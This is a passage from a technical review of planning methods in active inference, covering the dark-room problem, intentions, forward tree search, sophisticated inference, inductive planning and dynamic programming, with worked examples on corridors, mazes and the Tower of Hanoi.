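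This offers an answer to why precision shifts from one moment to the next, a question that Van de Cruys and colleagues leave partly open. It is less clear that it removes the need for two attitudes. If first priors have priority because they concern what matters to the agent, a Humean could say that they are desires. A goal that is years away also has to produce a feeling about it now. *Born to Act*, a preprint on desire as active inference, gives a central role to deferred action, which it says lets agents become aware of their own states over different timescales.

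### Why not settle for a predictable future?

An agent that avoids surprise should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark discussed this "dark-room problem" in 2012. For the student, leaving university is the dark room, because she would know that she won't have a degree, whereas the outcome is uncertain if she stays. The problem is to explain why she stays when leaving would make her future easier to predict.

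The standard reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. Sensations in a dark room vary little, but they are surprising to an animal whose model predicts food, light and company. Animals that live in caves have evolved models that predict those conditions. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck et al., 2013) adds that these expectations may be innate, such as an aversion to low blood sugar, or learned.

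The reply assumes that the agent already expects the better future. Hunger alone does not help because, as Klein points out, someone lying in a dark room could accurately predict that they will get hungrier and then die. The model has to treat being fed as normal. Evolution could supply that expectation, but it cannot have supplied an expectation of getting a degree. If nobody in the student's family has a degree, her experience doesn't supply that expectation either. *The Problems with Prediction* discusses a similar question from Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, of whether someone who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be surprising. The suggested answer is that a deeper expectation of acquiring resources outweighs the expectation of staying poor.

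The same answer could explain why the student stays, but if she had left, we could have cited a deep expectation of security instead. Sun and Firestone worry that the theory could explain any behaviour in this way. They compare such explanations to the behaviourist B.F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which the linguist Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty. They also argue that optimism presupposes desire, because which predictions count as optimistic depends on what a person wants. An ascetic may hopefully predict a day alone, and someone else a feast with friends. In the 2012 dialogue, Friston accepts that the principle is a tautology and compares it to natural selection. Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that the theory makes testable predictions once we specify an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations. For a distant goal like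 the degree, we would have to establish the relevant expectations before seeing what the student chooses.

*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) relies on curiosity instead. An agent that minimises free energy over a long period has to learn about its world, so it will leave the dark room even if this brings more surprise at first. Curiosity also gives the student a reason to stay. If she had no preference either way (0.5 for each outcome), staying would score 0.08 and leaving 0.69, because by staying she finds out whether she can do it. But if she had one exam left and a 99% chance of passing, staying would score 0.64, hardly better than leaving, because she would have almost nothing left to find out. A student who was only curious would therefore lose interest when she had nearly finished her degree. With her original preference of 0.9, staying scores 0.07 and leaving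 2.30, so she finishes.

Sun and Firestone ask whether the agent is supposed to minimise surprise over a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. They also mention terminally ill people who finally take a trip they have always wanted, despite having little time to use anything they learn. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not give a detailed explanation of riding rollercoasters or reading poetry, but they regard the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses, not as a hypothesis itself.

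Another option is to add a separate mechanism that seeks rewards. This would get an animal out of the room, but it gives up the idea that a single principle explains behavior. The mechanism may also be least useful for distant goals. *The Problems with Prediction* links such a mechanism to the finding that people and animals often choose a small reward now over a larger one later.

### Wanting and intending

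A student can want a degree, a year abroad and a full-time job, even if she cannot have all three. Once she decides on the degree, she stops asking whether to take it and starts planning how to pay for it. The philosopher Michael Bratman and others argue that intentions settle what to do and guide further planning in this way, and that we cannot reduce them to beliefs and desires.

The difference is clearest when two options are tied. In the example known as Buridan's ass, a donkey stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and must pick one or starve. Junker and colleagues argue that optimistic predictive processing cannot explain the choice, because both predictions are equally precise. A planning agent would not starve, because when two courses of action have the same G, the softmax gives each a probability of 0.5 and the agent picks one at random. But it picks again at the next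 step, and it favours the course it began only if it has made some progress on it, whereas a person who has decided has settled the question even before acting.

Friston and colleagues treat an intended state as a prior belief that the agent will bring that state about, and they penalize policies that would rule out that state. Junker and colleagues doubt that a prior over latent states is distinct enough from beliefs and desires to serve as an intention. They also consider treating the agent's chosen policy as the intention, but that policy follows from the agent's beliefs and preferences, so the intention would reduce to them. Some philosophers think beliefs and desires can explain intentions in this way.

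The penalty captures part of commitment. A good enough job offer could outweigh even a strong preference for the degree, but if the penalty is large enough, the student will not take any job that would end her studies. But the precision of the prior can't make it an intention, because she can be certain that she will be four years older by then without intending it. And if she intends to graduate but gives herself a 30% chance, the intended state has to be separate from her forecast, as her preference was.

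The penalty also takes the intended state as given. It does not explain how the student came to choose the degree over the year abroad, or how many failed exams should make her reconsider. If the university expelled her permanently, she would have to drop the intention, though she might keep wanting the degree for years.

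## Planning by searching forward through possible futures

The student deciding whether to stay at university had only two policies to compare, and we specified the probability of a degree under each. A planning agent usually has to calculate these probabilities by running its model forward. It starts from its present beliefs about the latent states and applies the transitions for the first action in a policy, which gives the probable states one step later. It then uses the likelihood to predict outcomes from those states, and scores them. It repeats this for the second action, starting from the predicted states, and so on up to the planning horizon. It adds up the scores, uses the softmax to choose an action, and plans again after the next observation.

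The predictions get vaguer with each step. Suppose each move to the right in the corridor of ten cells now has a 10% chance of leaving the agent where it was. After one move the agent expects to be in cell 2 with probability 0.9, and after two moves in cell 3 with probability 0.81. After nine moves it gives cell 10 a probability of only 0.39.

### The cost of search

Each extra step multiplies the number of policies by the number of actions. The figures in the table are for an agent that has five actions and can score a million policies per second.

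| Steps ahead | Policies | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | About a ten-thousandth of a second |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3 thousandths of a second |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 95,367,431,640,625 | 3 years |

The standard method also needs a lot of memory. *Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) shows that this memory grows in proportion to the number of policies times the horizon times the number of latent states. With five actions, ten steps and 64 states, the method must store 6.25 billion numbers.

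A designer can avoid this problem by giving the agent a short list of permitted policies, but then the agent can do no better than the best policy on the list. The other common solution is to plan fewer steps ahead.

### When the goal lies beyond the horizon

In the corridor, an agent that prefers only cell 10 has no reason to choose one direction over the other unless it plans all nine steps to the goal. If it plans only eight, the softmax gives each of its 256 policies the same probability. Half of those policies begin with a move left, so the agent is as likely to go left as right. Raising the precision doesn't help, because it multiplies equal scores by the same number.

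An agent with a short horizon may still find the goal by chance. If the corridor agent plans three steps ahead and chooses at random between tied policies, it will wander for 42 steps on average before it reaches cell 7, where cell 10 comes within its horizon. In a corridor of 100 cells, it would wander for 9,312 steps on average.

A graded preference gives the agent a direction but can also trap it, as in the hairpin corridor. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, simulated a rat in an eight-by-eight maze where some squares gave a mild shock. The rat knew where the shocks were and preferred squares closer to a target near the centre. When it planned fewer than four steps ahead, it walked to the near side of a barrier of shock squares and stayed there, because every short excursion scored worse than staying put. When it planned four steps ahead, it took the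 shortest route, which was eight moves long and sometimes led away from the target. The agent therefore has to plan far enough ahead to get past the worst detour, but not as far as the end of the route.

Curiosity can also keep an agent moving when its preferences give no direction. In another simulation, the rat had no preferred location and did not know where the shocks were. It visited nearly every square in 64 moves because it expected to learn more from squares it had not yet tried. Without the information term, it found a safe square and stayed there. Curiosity would not help the corridor agent, which has nothing left to learn about its corridor.

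Horizons also matter in continuous worlds, where an agent cannot list every policy. In *JAXbounce*, Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a Pong-like game in which a bat has to meet a falling ball. Each step lasts a sixtieth of a second. The agent's only preference is for contact between bat and ball, which it senses through a signal that stays close to zero until the two nearly touch. At each step it draws a few hundred random plans, predicts the result of each, and carries out the first action of the best one.

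Kaul and colleagues compared horizons of 20, 60 and 100 steps, with 300 plans per step. Agents with shorter horizons caught fewer balls, especially in the hardest version, where the ball fell at an angle and at an unknown speed. Given the game's design, the likely reason is that an agent with a 20-step horizon finds hardly any difference between its plans until contact is 20 steps away. By then it has a third of a second left, in which the bat can cover at most a sixth of the field's width.

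Drawing more plans also improved the catch rate, and 300 gave the best balance between catches and computing time. But an agent with 300 plans and a horizon of 100 steps runs its model about 4.5 million times to try to catch one ball in a 150-step trial.

### Fixed plans and plans that respond

All the policies so far have been fixed sequences of actions, an approach engineers call open-loop planning. In closed-loop planning, later actions depend on what the agent has found by then. Friston and colleagues illustrate the difference with a three-armed slot machine that works like the T-shaped maze described earlier. The middle arm is a cue that reveals whether the left or the right arm pays. Unlike in the maze, the losing arm reduces the player's winnings.

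In their simulation, a rat makes two moves in such a maze, and the cue is right 95% of the time. On the log scale of the rat's preferences, the reward is worth 2 and the punishment −2. The table gives the expected payoff of several plans, excluding any value the rat places on information. The last column assumes that visiting the cue is slightly unpleasant, worth −1.

| Plan | Harmless cue | Unpleasant cue |
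|---|---|---|
| Stay in the centre | 0 | 0 |
| Stay, then go left | 0 | 0 |
| Visit the cue, then go left | 0 | −1 |
| Visit the cue, then go where it points | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The first three plans are fixed sequences, and none of them gives the rat a reason to visit the cue. The last plan is closed-loop, and it is the best in both columns. Friston and colleagues say that the game would confound an agent that follows ordinary Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. That is true only if the agent compares fixed sequences. Wei (2024) points out in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* that the best reward-maximising policy in such problems already gathers information when it is useful, because it accounts for how later observations will change its actions.

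Replanning after every observation is not the same as planning in advance how to respond to each possible observation. A rat that happened to visit the cue could replan and go to the correct arm. But while it is still in the centre, deciding whether to visit the cue, it has to know that it will be able to respond to what it finds. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) gives the example of a short route with an obstacle blocking either the left or the right passage. An open-loop planner scores "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" separately, and each seems risky. It may therefore choose a long, safe route, even though it could have seen which passage was open if it had taken the short one.

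### Sophisticated inference

Friston and colleagues build closed-loop planning into active inference with a method they call sophisticated inference. The name comes from economics, where a player is more sophisticated the more layers of beliefs about beliefs they can handle. A simpler agent asks what would happen if it took an action. A sophisticated agent also asks what it would then believe, and what it would do next. In simplified notation, the score of an action u for an agent with beliefs b is

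G(b, u) = g(b, u) + E[G(b′, u′)]

where g is the risk plus ambiguity of the next step, b′ is what the agent would believe after the next outcome, and u′ is the action it would then take. E is an average over the outcomes that might follow u and over the actions the agent might then choose, weighted by the softmax of their own scores. To find those scores the agent applies the same formula again, one step further on, until it reaches the horizon.

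In the T-maze, the agent imagines visiting the cue and seeing it point left. It would then be 95% sure that the reward was on the left, and going left would score well. It does the same for the cue pointing right. Since it could make a good choice in either case, visiting the cue gets a good score.

Friston and colleagues ran 32 trials in which, after the first couple, the reward was always on the left. A rat that used this method to look two moves ahead visited the cue confidently and started going straight to the reward at trial 16. A rat that looked only one move ahead was less sure what to do, but it visited the cue for information and switched earlier, at trial 10. The rats differed much more when the cue was unpleasant. The first still visited it and switched at trial 12, while the second never left the centre. This comparison does not show that closed-loop planning caused these differences,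 because the second rat also looked less far ahead.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that the recursive method maximises reward over any finite horizon, whereas the standard method is guaranteed to do so only for a single step. They assume that the agent's inferences are exact and its preferences are sharp enough for reward to outweigh everything else.

The drawback is that the tree now branches over possible outcomes as well as the agent's possible actions. The eight-by-eight maze has five actions and 64 locations, so each step multiplies the number of paths by 320. There are about 10 billion paths for a horizon of four and a million billion for a horizon of six. Friston and colleagues prune the tree by having the agent stop following a branch when the probability of an action or an outcome falls below 1/16. In the maze, this left several hundred paths, which a personal computer evaluated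 in a few hundred milliseconds.

Pruning works well here because the rat knows where each move will take it. If an action could have twenty equally likely results, each would have a probability of 1/20 and the rule would discard them all. It would also discard a 5% chance of disaster, however bad. But if the goal is beyond the horizon and the agent has no other preferences, the rule prunes none of its five actions, because each has a probability of 0.2.

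### Growing the tree selectively

The branching-time active inference of Champion and colleagues does not start with a full tree. The agent's model of the future begins with the present state, and the agent adds possible future states one at a time while it plans. It decides where to add them by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs also use. Starting from the present, the agent repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

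average score + 2C √(2 ln n / m)

where higher scores are better, n is the number of times the search has visited the current point, m is the number of times it has tried this branch, and C is a constant set by the designer. The second term is large for neglected branches. If C is 1 and the search has visited a point 100 times, a branch it has tried 10 times gets a bonus of 1.92, and one it has tried 90 times gets 0.64. This bonus encourages exploration of the tree, whereas epistemic value encourages exploration of the world.

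When the search reaches the edge of the tree, the agent adds new states there, calculates their expected free energy and updates the scores of the branches. Champion and colleagues describe two ways to update the scores. Accumulating them forward, from the present towards the tips of the tree, is related to standard active inference, which adds up expected free energy along each policy. Passing them backward, from the tips to the present, is related to sophisticated inference, because the score of a first action then reflects what could follow it.

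The memory required depends on how many times the agent expands the tree, not on how many policies exist. With 64 states and 1,000 expansions, the agent stores about 64,000 numbers, compared with 6.25 billion for the full list of ten-step policies. Champion and colleagues note that programs have mastered even Go by expanding only a small part of its tree.

However, the search needs differences in score to guide it. If the corridor agent prefers only cell 10, every branch scores the same for eight moves, so the search explores them evenly and fills in almost the whole tree before it finds the goal.

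### The Reactivity Maze

Nuijten and de Vries designed a test that separates the drive to seek information from the ability to respond to it. In their Reactivity Maze, five locations form a ring, and one of two neighbouring locations is the goal. Visiting a cue reveals which one, but this takes a step, carries a small penalty, and returns the agent to a random place on the ring. The maze also has a safe sink that the agent cannot leave.

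The agent controls a knob with settings from 0 to 4. At 4, its moves around the ring always work. At lower settings they sometimes drop it into the sink, and at 0 they always do. The agent receives its reward at the end:

- 1 for reaching the goal with the knob at 4
- −1 for being anywhere else on the ring with the knob at 4
- 0.33 for being in the sink
- −0.33 for being outside the sink with the knob below 4

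An agent that skips the cue and guesses between the two possible goals has an expected reward of 0, so it would do better to settle for the sink. An agent that visits the cue and then responds to what it has learned has an expected reward of 1. If it has to fix its moves in advance, however, its expected reward is −0.6, because it doesn't know where on the ring it will land after the cue, and any fixed move has a one-in-five chance of reaching the goal.

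Nuijten and de Vries compared six methods over 100 episodes each. All of them planned three steps ahead and replanned after every step. The first four rows of the table list versions of a method that finds a plan by adjusting a single probability distribution over future states and actions, without searching a tree.

| Method | Seeks information | Later actions can respond | Best outcome | Ended in sink | Visited cue | Average reward |
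|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | No | Yes | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.33 |
| Preferences, corrected for optimistic inference | No | Yes | 44% | 0% | 0% | −0.12 |
| Full method | Yes | Yes | 98% | 0% | 100% | 0.97 |
| Full method, later actions fixed | Yes | No | 1% | 43% | 100% | −0.06 |
| Standard expected free energy | Yes | No | 12% | 46% | 55% | 0.07 |
| Sophisticated inference | Yes | Yes | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0.93 |

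The correction in the second row stops the agent from treating lucky outcomes as something it can bring about. That agent never visited the cue and reached the right goal about as often as it would have by guessing.

The agent in the fourth row visited the cue every time and could replan afterwards, yet it almost never reached the goal. Its average reward implies that it finished about half the episodes outside the sink with the knob below 4. A likely explanation is that, while still at the cue, it expected any fixed move to fail four times out of five and turned the knob down to make the sink more likely. By the time it landed on the ring and knew which way to go, it could no longer get the best outcome.

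The full method did as well as sophisticated inference, within the margin of error. Nuijten and de Vries conclude that the advantage of sophisticated inference comes from combining a drive for information with actions that can respond to what the agent learns, and that tree search is only one way to do this. The results support that conclusion for this maze, which they built to require both. They do not claim that their method needs less computation, and a maze with 35 combinations of location and knob setting is too small to show whether it does.

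### Information the agent cannot use

Expected free energy rewards information even when it doesn't help the agent reach a goal. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that their agent seeks more information than its task requires, and they consider this curiosity an advantage. Wei warns that such an agent may be "distracted" from its task.

The bird that explored the young bush because it only mildly preferred berries shows how this can happen. The young bush never does better than the old one, so finding out whether the year is wet can't help the bird get more food. In decision theory, the value of information is the improvement an agent can expect from acting on it, so the value here is zero. Yet whenever the bird's preference for berries is below about 0.72, it will choose the young bush and give up a better chance of food for information it can't use.

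Wei's own analysis partly defends adding epistemic value. An open-loop planner undervalues information because it does not account for its ability to respond to later observations. Epistemic value makes up for some of this, and Wei proves that it tightens the bound on how far the planner can fall short of the best policy. The proof assumes that preferences are strong enough to keep the agent on task and that each observation is informative enough to narrow about seven equally likely possibilities down to one. The defence does not apply to sophisticated inference, which already accounts for how the agent will use what it learns, so epistemic value there is an extra reward for information whose usefulness has already been counted.

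A designer can reduce the distraction by strengthening the preferences. Wei shows that multiplying the log preferences by a number λ has the same effect as dividing the weight on information by λ. Schneider (2021), in *Active Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, makes a similar point about preferences shaped like a bell curve around a target, where halving the curve's width makes the target count four times as much. If the curve is too narrow, the agent may never explore enough to find a good solution, and if it is too wide, the agent may keep exploring after it has learned the task. Schneider concludes that the designer must still balance exploring against pursuing the goal. Schneider's thesis also argues that the information term comes from an unjustified approximation in the derivation of G, and that it disappears if the derivation is exact.

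Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, reply that the theory itself sets the balance between reward and information. They show that minimising G is equivalent to maximising reward plus information gain, with a weight of exactly 1 on the information when it is measured in natural-log units. This holds when observing something does not change it, as with a medical scan but not a biopsy. They compared this weight with a larger one and with a weight of 0, which makes the planner maximise reward alone. Within each task, all the planners looked equally far ahead. The table gives their average rewards.

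| Task | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose tests, then diagnose one of four conditions | −2.37 | −1.50 | −3.63 (weight 100) |
| Inspect four options, then choose one | 5.65 | 6.27 | 3.78 (weight 100) |
| Collect good rocks from a map with eight rocks | 11.75 | 19.57 | 20.82 (weight 5) |
| Find faults in eight components | −17.85 | −20.60 | −22.82 (weight 5) |

A weight of 1 did best in the first two tasks and much better than 0 in the third. In the fourth, it raised the share of correct diagnoses from 73% to 88%, but the drawbacks of the extra testing outweighed the benefit. A weight of 1 also led to too much exploration in a simple task where mistakes did little harm.

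These results make 1 a good default, but the designer still has to choose how to weigh information against reward. Rewards are measured in points, and multiplying all the points in a task by ten would make information count for a tenth as much relative to reward. Kaul and colleagues multiplied the pragmatic value by five and capped the value of information when they added the information term to their ball game so that an agent could learn about friction on the bat.

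Epistemic value seems to help most when the planning horizon is too short for the agent to see how information will lead to reward. In one of Cooper and Velasquez's tasks, the agent has to find a target among 64 tiles by using scans that each divide the tiles into two groups. Even with error-free scans, it would need six to identify the tile, but the agents planned only two steps ahead. The reward-only planner found the target in 2.5% of trials, because it could not foresee how a scan would eventually lead to the right tile. The agent with a weight of 1 found it in 66.5%, because it valued each scan immediately. But on a larger rock-collecting map, with eleven rocks, the two planners earned the same average reward, 13.64. Both planned two steps ahead, and both checked only the nearest rock, took it if it was good, and left. Cooper and Velasquez could not test whether a third step would have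 helped, because the search would have taken too long.

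## Planning by working backward from the goal

If an agent prefers only its goal, a forward search gives it no direction until the search reaches the goal. The agent can avoid this by starting from the goal and working out which states lead to it. Da Costa and colleagues trace this approach, called backward induction, to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1913 to prove that chess has optimal strategies. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston and colleagues add a simplified version to active inference and call it inductive planning.

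### Six rooms and a dead end

The agent needs an intended state and a list of possible moves. It then works as follows:

1. It marks the intended state.
2. It marks every state from which one move leads to a marked state.
3. It repeats the second step until the marked states include its present state.
4. It goes back to the marks it had one round earlier and gives a penalty, H, to any next state outside them.
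5. It adds H to the expected free energy, G, of each action and applies the softmax to −G − H.

Suppose an agent in room 1 intends to reach room 6. Room 1 has doors to rooms 2, 3 and 5. Room 2 leads to room 4, room 3 leads to room 2, and room 4 leads to room 6. The doors open in one direction only, and room 5 has no exit. The agent can also stay where it is.

| Rounds of marking | Marked rooms |
|---|---|
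| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 4, 6 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |

Room 1 is first marked after three rounds, so the goal is three moves away, and the next room must be one of those marked after two rounds. Of those, the agent can reach only room 2. The penalty applies to room 5, the dead end, but also to room 3, because the route through it takes one move longer. Inductive planning therefore keeps the agent on a shortest path, which is stricter than keeping it out of dead ends.

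Now suppose room 5 contains food. The agent assigns a preference of 0.5 to that room and 0.1 to each of the others. It can always see which room it is in, so G is −ln of the preference. The penalty is −ln 0.001, or 6.91.

| Move from room 1 | G | H | G + H | Probability using G alone | Probability using G + H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2.30 | 6.91 | 9.21 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Room 2 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.125 | 0.993 |
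| Room 3 | 2.30 | 6.91 | 9.21 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Room 5 | 0.69 | 6.91 | 7.60 | 0.625 | 0.005 |

Without the penalty, the agent will probably go into room 5 for the food and never get out. With the penalty, it almost always heads for the goal, although it still evaluates only one move ahead. The food could outweigh the penalty only if the agent preferred room 5 more than a thousand times as strongly as room 2.

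### Pong, a maze and the Tower of Hanoi

Friston and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated game of Pong, modelled on the experiment with living neurons reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. A ball bounces diagonally around a box, one square per step, and the agent moves a paddle one square wide along the bottom. The agent starts with correct beliefs about how states follow one another but has to learn what each state looks like. When the paddle misses, the agent receives random sensory input. It learns that misses make its observations unpredictable, which raises ambiguity, so it tries to hit the ball even though nothing rewards it for hits.

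On a board five squares wide and six high, an agent with no intended state managed rallies of up to seven hits within two minutes of simulated time. On a board eight wide and four high, it managed four at most. The second board is harder because the ball comes back to the bottom every six steps instead of every ten, and sometimes lands six squares from where it last landed instead of at most two. The paddle has to move at every step to reach a ball that lands six squares away, so an agent that reacts only when a miss is imminent starts too late.

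Friston and colleagues then made the states in which the paddle hits the ball into intended states. On the wide board, the agent with these intended states had rallies of four to six hits after about a minute and played fluently after about three. They ran it for four minutes but show the other agent for only two, so the fluent play has no direct comparison. In those first two minutes, the other agent had rallies of one to four hits. The agent with intended states also had more information, because the designer had specified which states to aim for.

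In the maze described earlier, how strongly the agent preferred white squares determined whether it would cut across a black one. The agent had first explored for 256 steps, drawn by the information in squares it had not visited, and learned which squares were black. When it then preferred white only about 2.7 times as strongly as black, moves onto black squares stayed on its list of possible moves, and the preference affected only G. When it preferred white about 55 times as strongly, it removed those moves from the list before it began marking, so it treated black squares as walls.

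The Tower of Hanoi puzzle tests longer plans. This version has no rule about ball size, so all 360 arrangements of four balls on three towers are allowed. The agents had 12 moves for each problem, and some problems needed eight or more. Only the agent with an intended state solved every problem.

Working backward took little computation because the agent only had to record whether one arrangement could lead to another. There are 129,600 pairs of arrangements, so 64 rounds of marking take at most about 8.3 million yes-or-no checks, which a computer can do in milliseconds. With five possible actions, a forward search of 12 moves would require scoring 244,140,625 policies.

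### What the agent has to know

Friston and colleagues say that inductive planning suits only agents with precise goals and precise knowledge of how states follow one another. *From pixels to planning* (2024), which uses the method in a model that plays simple video games, also limits it to cases where the transitions between states are known precisely.

The condition matters because the marking treats all moves with a probability above a small threshold as equally possible. Suppose room 1 also has a slide that takes the agent to room 4 one time in ten and otherwise drops it into room 5. If the threshold is below 10%, room 4 counts as one move away and room 6 as two. The agent then penalises every next room except rooms 4 and 6, so the safe route through room 2 gets the full penalty of 6.91. The slide gets only 6.22, because it has a one-in-ten chance of avoiding the penalty. The probability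 that the agent takes the safe route falls from 0.99 to 0.05, and the slide becomes its most likely choice.

A graded penalty would remove part of the problem. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) uses a penalty that reflects each state's distance from the intended state. Such a penalty would be lower for room 2, which is two moves from the goal, than for room 5, which has no route to it.

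The agent also has to know where it is. If it is unsure, it keeps marking states until the probability that it is in a marked state stops rising. An agent that cannot tell whether it is in room 1 or room 4 needs three rounds of marking to cover room 1, so it no longer penalises staying in room 4.

Friston and colleagues defend these conditions in two ways. They argue that nobody can form an intention without specifying fairly precisely what they intend, and that an agent which minimises expected free energy learns precise transitions anyway. The first argument fits "reach room 6" better than "have a good career", which many different states would satisfy. The method allows several intended states, but the agent heads for whichever is fewest steps away, so a student with this goal would take the first acceptable job she could get. The second argument holds only where the world is regular.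 If the slide fails nine times in ten, its outcome remains uncertain even after the agent has learned those odds.

Finally, the agent needs a list of every state. Four balls on three towers can be arranged in 360 ways, five in 2,520, and ten in about 240 million. Inductive planning avoids exponential growth in the number of policies, but the number of states can also grow exponentially as a problem gains parts. This is one reason to look for more compact models, such as the successor representations that Rangarajan and Rao use.

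### Does an intended state make behaviour intentional?

Friston and colleagues see inductive planning as more than a way to save computation. They use it to distinguish three kinds of behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | What guides the action | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Predicted sensations or a stored rule, with no anticipation of consequences | A thermostat |
| Sentient | The observations the agent expects each action to lead to | Perhaps insects |
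| Intentional | A latent state that the agent intends to reach | Perhaps mammals |

As with "belief", they use these words in a narrow technical sense. The distinctions between the models are clear, but the one between the last two may have little to do with intention.

The definition depends on the goal being a latent state. In the Tower of Hanoi, however, every arrangement looks different, so a goal defined by what the agent sees could specify the same arrangement as a latent-state goal.

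Behaviour alone may not show which kind of agent we are watching. In Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, an agent uses rewards to learn a score for each action in each state. Friston and colleagues count such an agent as reactive, but once trained in the corridor it would walk straight to cell 10, just as an agent with an intended state would. Moving the goal is a better test, because an agent that plans can recalculate while a Q-learning agent has to relearn its scores. When Paul and colleagues moved the goal in their grid, the Q-learning agent did worse than one moving at random. But the agent that did best had a preference for an outcome, so under these definitions it would be only sentient.

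Friston and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning cannot explain sentient or intentional behaviour. This is plausible for the neurons in the dish, because nobody knows what would act as a reward for them, but it is too strong as a claim about planning. Some reinforcement learning methods plan with a model, and a reward for reaching room 6 sooner would also lead such a planner through rooms 2 and 4.

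The meaning of "intentional" has also changed. *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, an earlier paper in the same tradition, uses "intentional behaviour" for choosing actions according to beliefs about their consequences, which the later definitions call sentient. An agent can meet the later definition of "intentional" without knowing that it acts. In *From pixels to planning*, the top level of the game-playing model predicts a path to a rewarded event, and lower levels move the paddle to make the prediction come true. The agent has no representation of its own actions and, from its point of view, events unfold as it expected. People who intend something normally expect to bring it about themselves, so such a model leaves out a central part of intention.

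### Filling in a table from the last step

Paul and colleagues use dynamic programming, a method from control theory, to keep the probabilities that inductive planning discards. Their agent starts with the last decision before the horizon. For every situation it could be in, it scores each action by how closely the outcome would match its preferences, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities of choosing each action. It then moves back one step and scores each action again, this time adding the average score of what it would go on to do. It repeats this until it reaches the present, when it has a table that covers every situation at every step.

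The formula is the same recursion as in sophisticated inference, but working backward from the goal takes less computation. A forward search may reach the same cell by thousands of routes and work out what comes next each time, while the backward method works it out once and stores the result in a table.

| Method | How the calculation grows | With 100 states, 4 actions and 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
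| Standard active inference | States × actions^steps | About 10²⁰ |
| Sophisticated inference without pruning | (States × actions)^steps | About 10⁷⁸ |
| Dynamic programming | States × actions × steps | 12,000 |

These numbers follow from the formulas that Paul and colleagues give, although the paper prints smaller numbers. The last number is how many scores the table contains. Each score is an average over possible next states, so the actual amount of computation is somewhat greater, though still tiny by comparison.

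In the corridor, the table also improves the agent's choices. An agent in cell 1 plans nine steps ahead and, at the final step only, prefers cell 10 (0.91 against 0.01 for each other cell). If it scores all 512 fixed sequences and adds up their probabilities, it moves right with probability 0.57, because most of the sequences that begin with a move to the right go wrong later. With the table, the probability is 0.98, because the agent expects to choose well in cell 2 and so gives little weight to the mistakes it could make there.

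In the grid simulations, Paul and colleagues compared this agent with Dyna-Q, a reinforcement-learning method that also learns a model. Some grids had a 25% error rate in both movement and observation. The two methods performed about equally well when the goal stayed in place, and the active inference agent did better when the goal moved. In the first few attempts, however, it took longer than an agent moving at random. Paul and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since the agent had to learn the layout before the table became useful.

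The table lists observations rather than beliefs, which limits its usefulness when different states look alike. If cells 1 and 10 of the corridor look the same, the table gives the same action for both at any given step, even if the agent remembers how it got there. The table could instead have a row for each belief, but it would need infinitely many rows because probabilities vary continuously.

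Paul and colleagues' agents can learn a graded preference through Z-learning, which reaches a similar result without a map. If only cell 10 is desirable at first, the first walk along the corridor raises the desirability of cell 9, the second also raises that of cell 8, and cell 1 changes only on the ninth. The information travels backward as in dynamic programming, but only as the agent gains experience. The designer also has to set a constant that controls how the learning rate falls over time, though Paul and colleagues found that the results did not depend heavily on it.

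### When a state has no fixed value

Dynamic programming normally relies on a value function, which gives each state a number for how well the agent can expect to do from there. The number must not depend on how the agent reached the state or how often it goes there. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) shows that expected free energy has no such function when it scores a closed-loop policy as a whole.

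Suppose an agent makes one move, left or right, with a preference of 0.8 for the left and 0.2 for the right. It sees where it lands, so G is the divergence between where it expects to be and where it prefers to be. Always going left scores 0.22, and always going right scores 1.61. If each side had a fixed value, an agent that went left 80% of the time would score the weighted average of the two, 0.50. Its actual score is 0, the lowest and best possible, because its predictions match its preferences. No pair of fixed values for left and right can produce this result, because an average cannot be lower than both of its inputs.

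Paul and colleagues avoid the difficulty by measuring risk separately for each action in each situation. Milosevic and colleagues measure it across everything the policy might do, including its own random choices, so the value of visiting a state depends on how likely the policy already is to visit it. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston and colleagues draw a related contrast when they say that planning rests on functions of beliefs about states, not on values of the states themselves.

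The problem is still tractable because it is convex, so any local minimum of the score is also a global minimum. To show this, Milosevic and colleagues describe a policy by the probability of each state and action at each step. The preference and ambiguity terms are then weighted sums of these probabilities. The remaining term rewards the agent for spreading its visits over many states, and it gives the score its curvature.

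The slope of the bowl does behave like a value function, as long as the policy stays fixed. For each state, the agent calculates a temporary reward:

reward = ln(preference for the state) − ln(probability of being there under the current policy)

This leaves out a constant that is the same for every state, and it assumes that the agent sees its state. The reward is higher for states that the agent prefers but rarely visits. Suppose the agent in the example starts by going left or right with equal probability. Going left has a reward of 0.47, and going right has a reward of −0.92. Multiplying each probability by e to the power of its reward gives the best policy, which is to go left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. Both rewards are now zero, so the policy stops changing.

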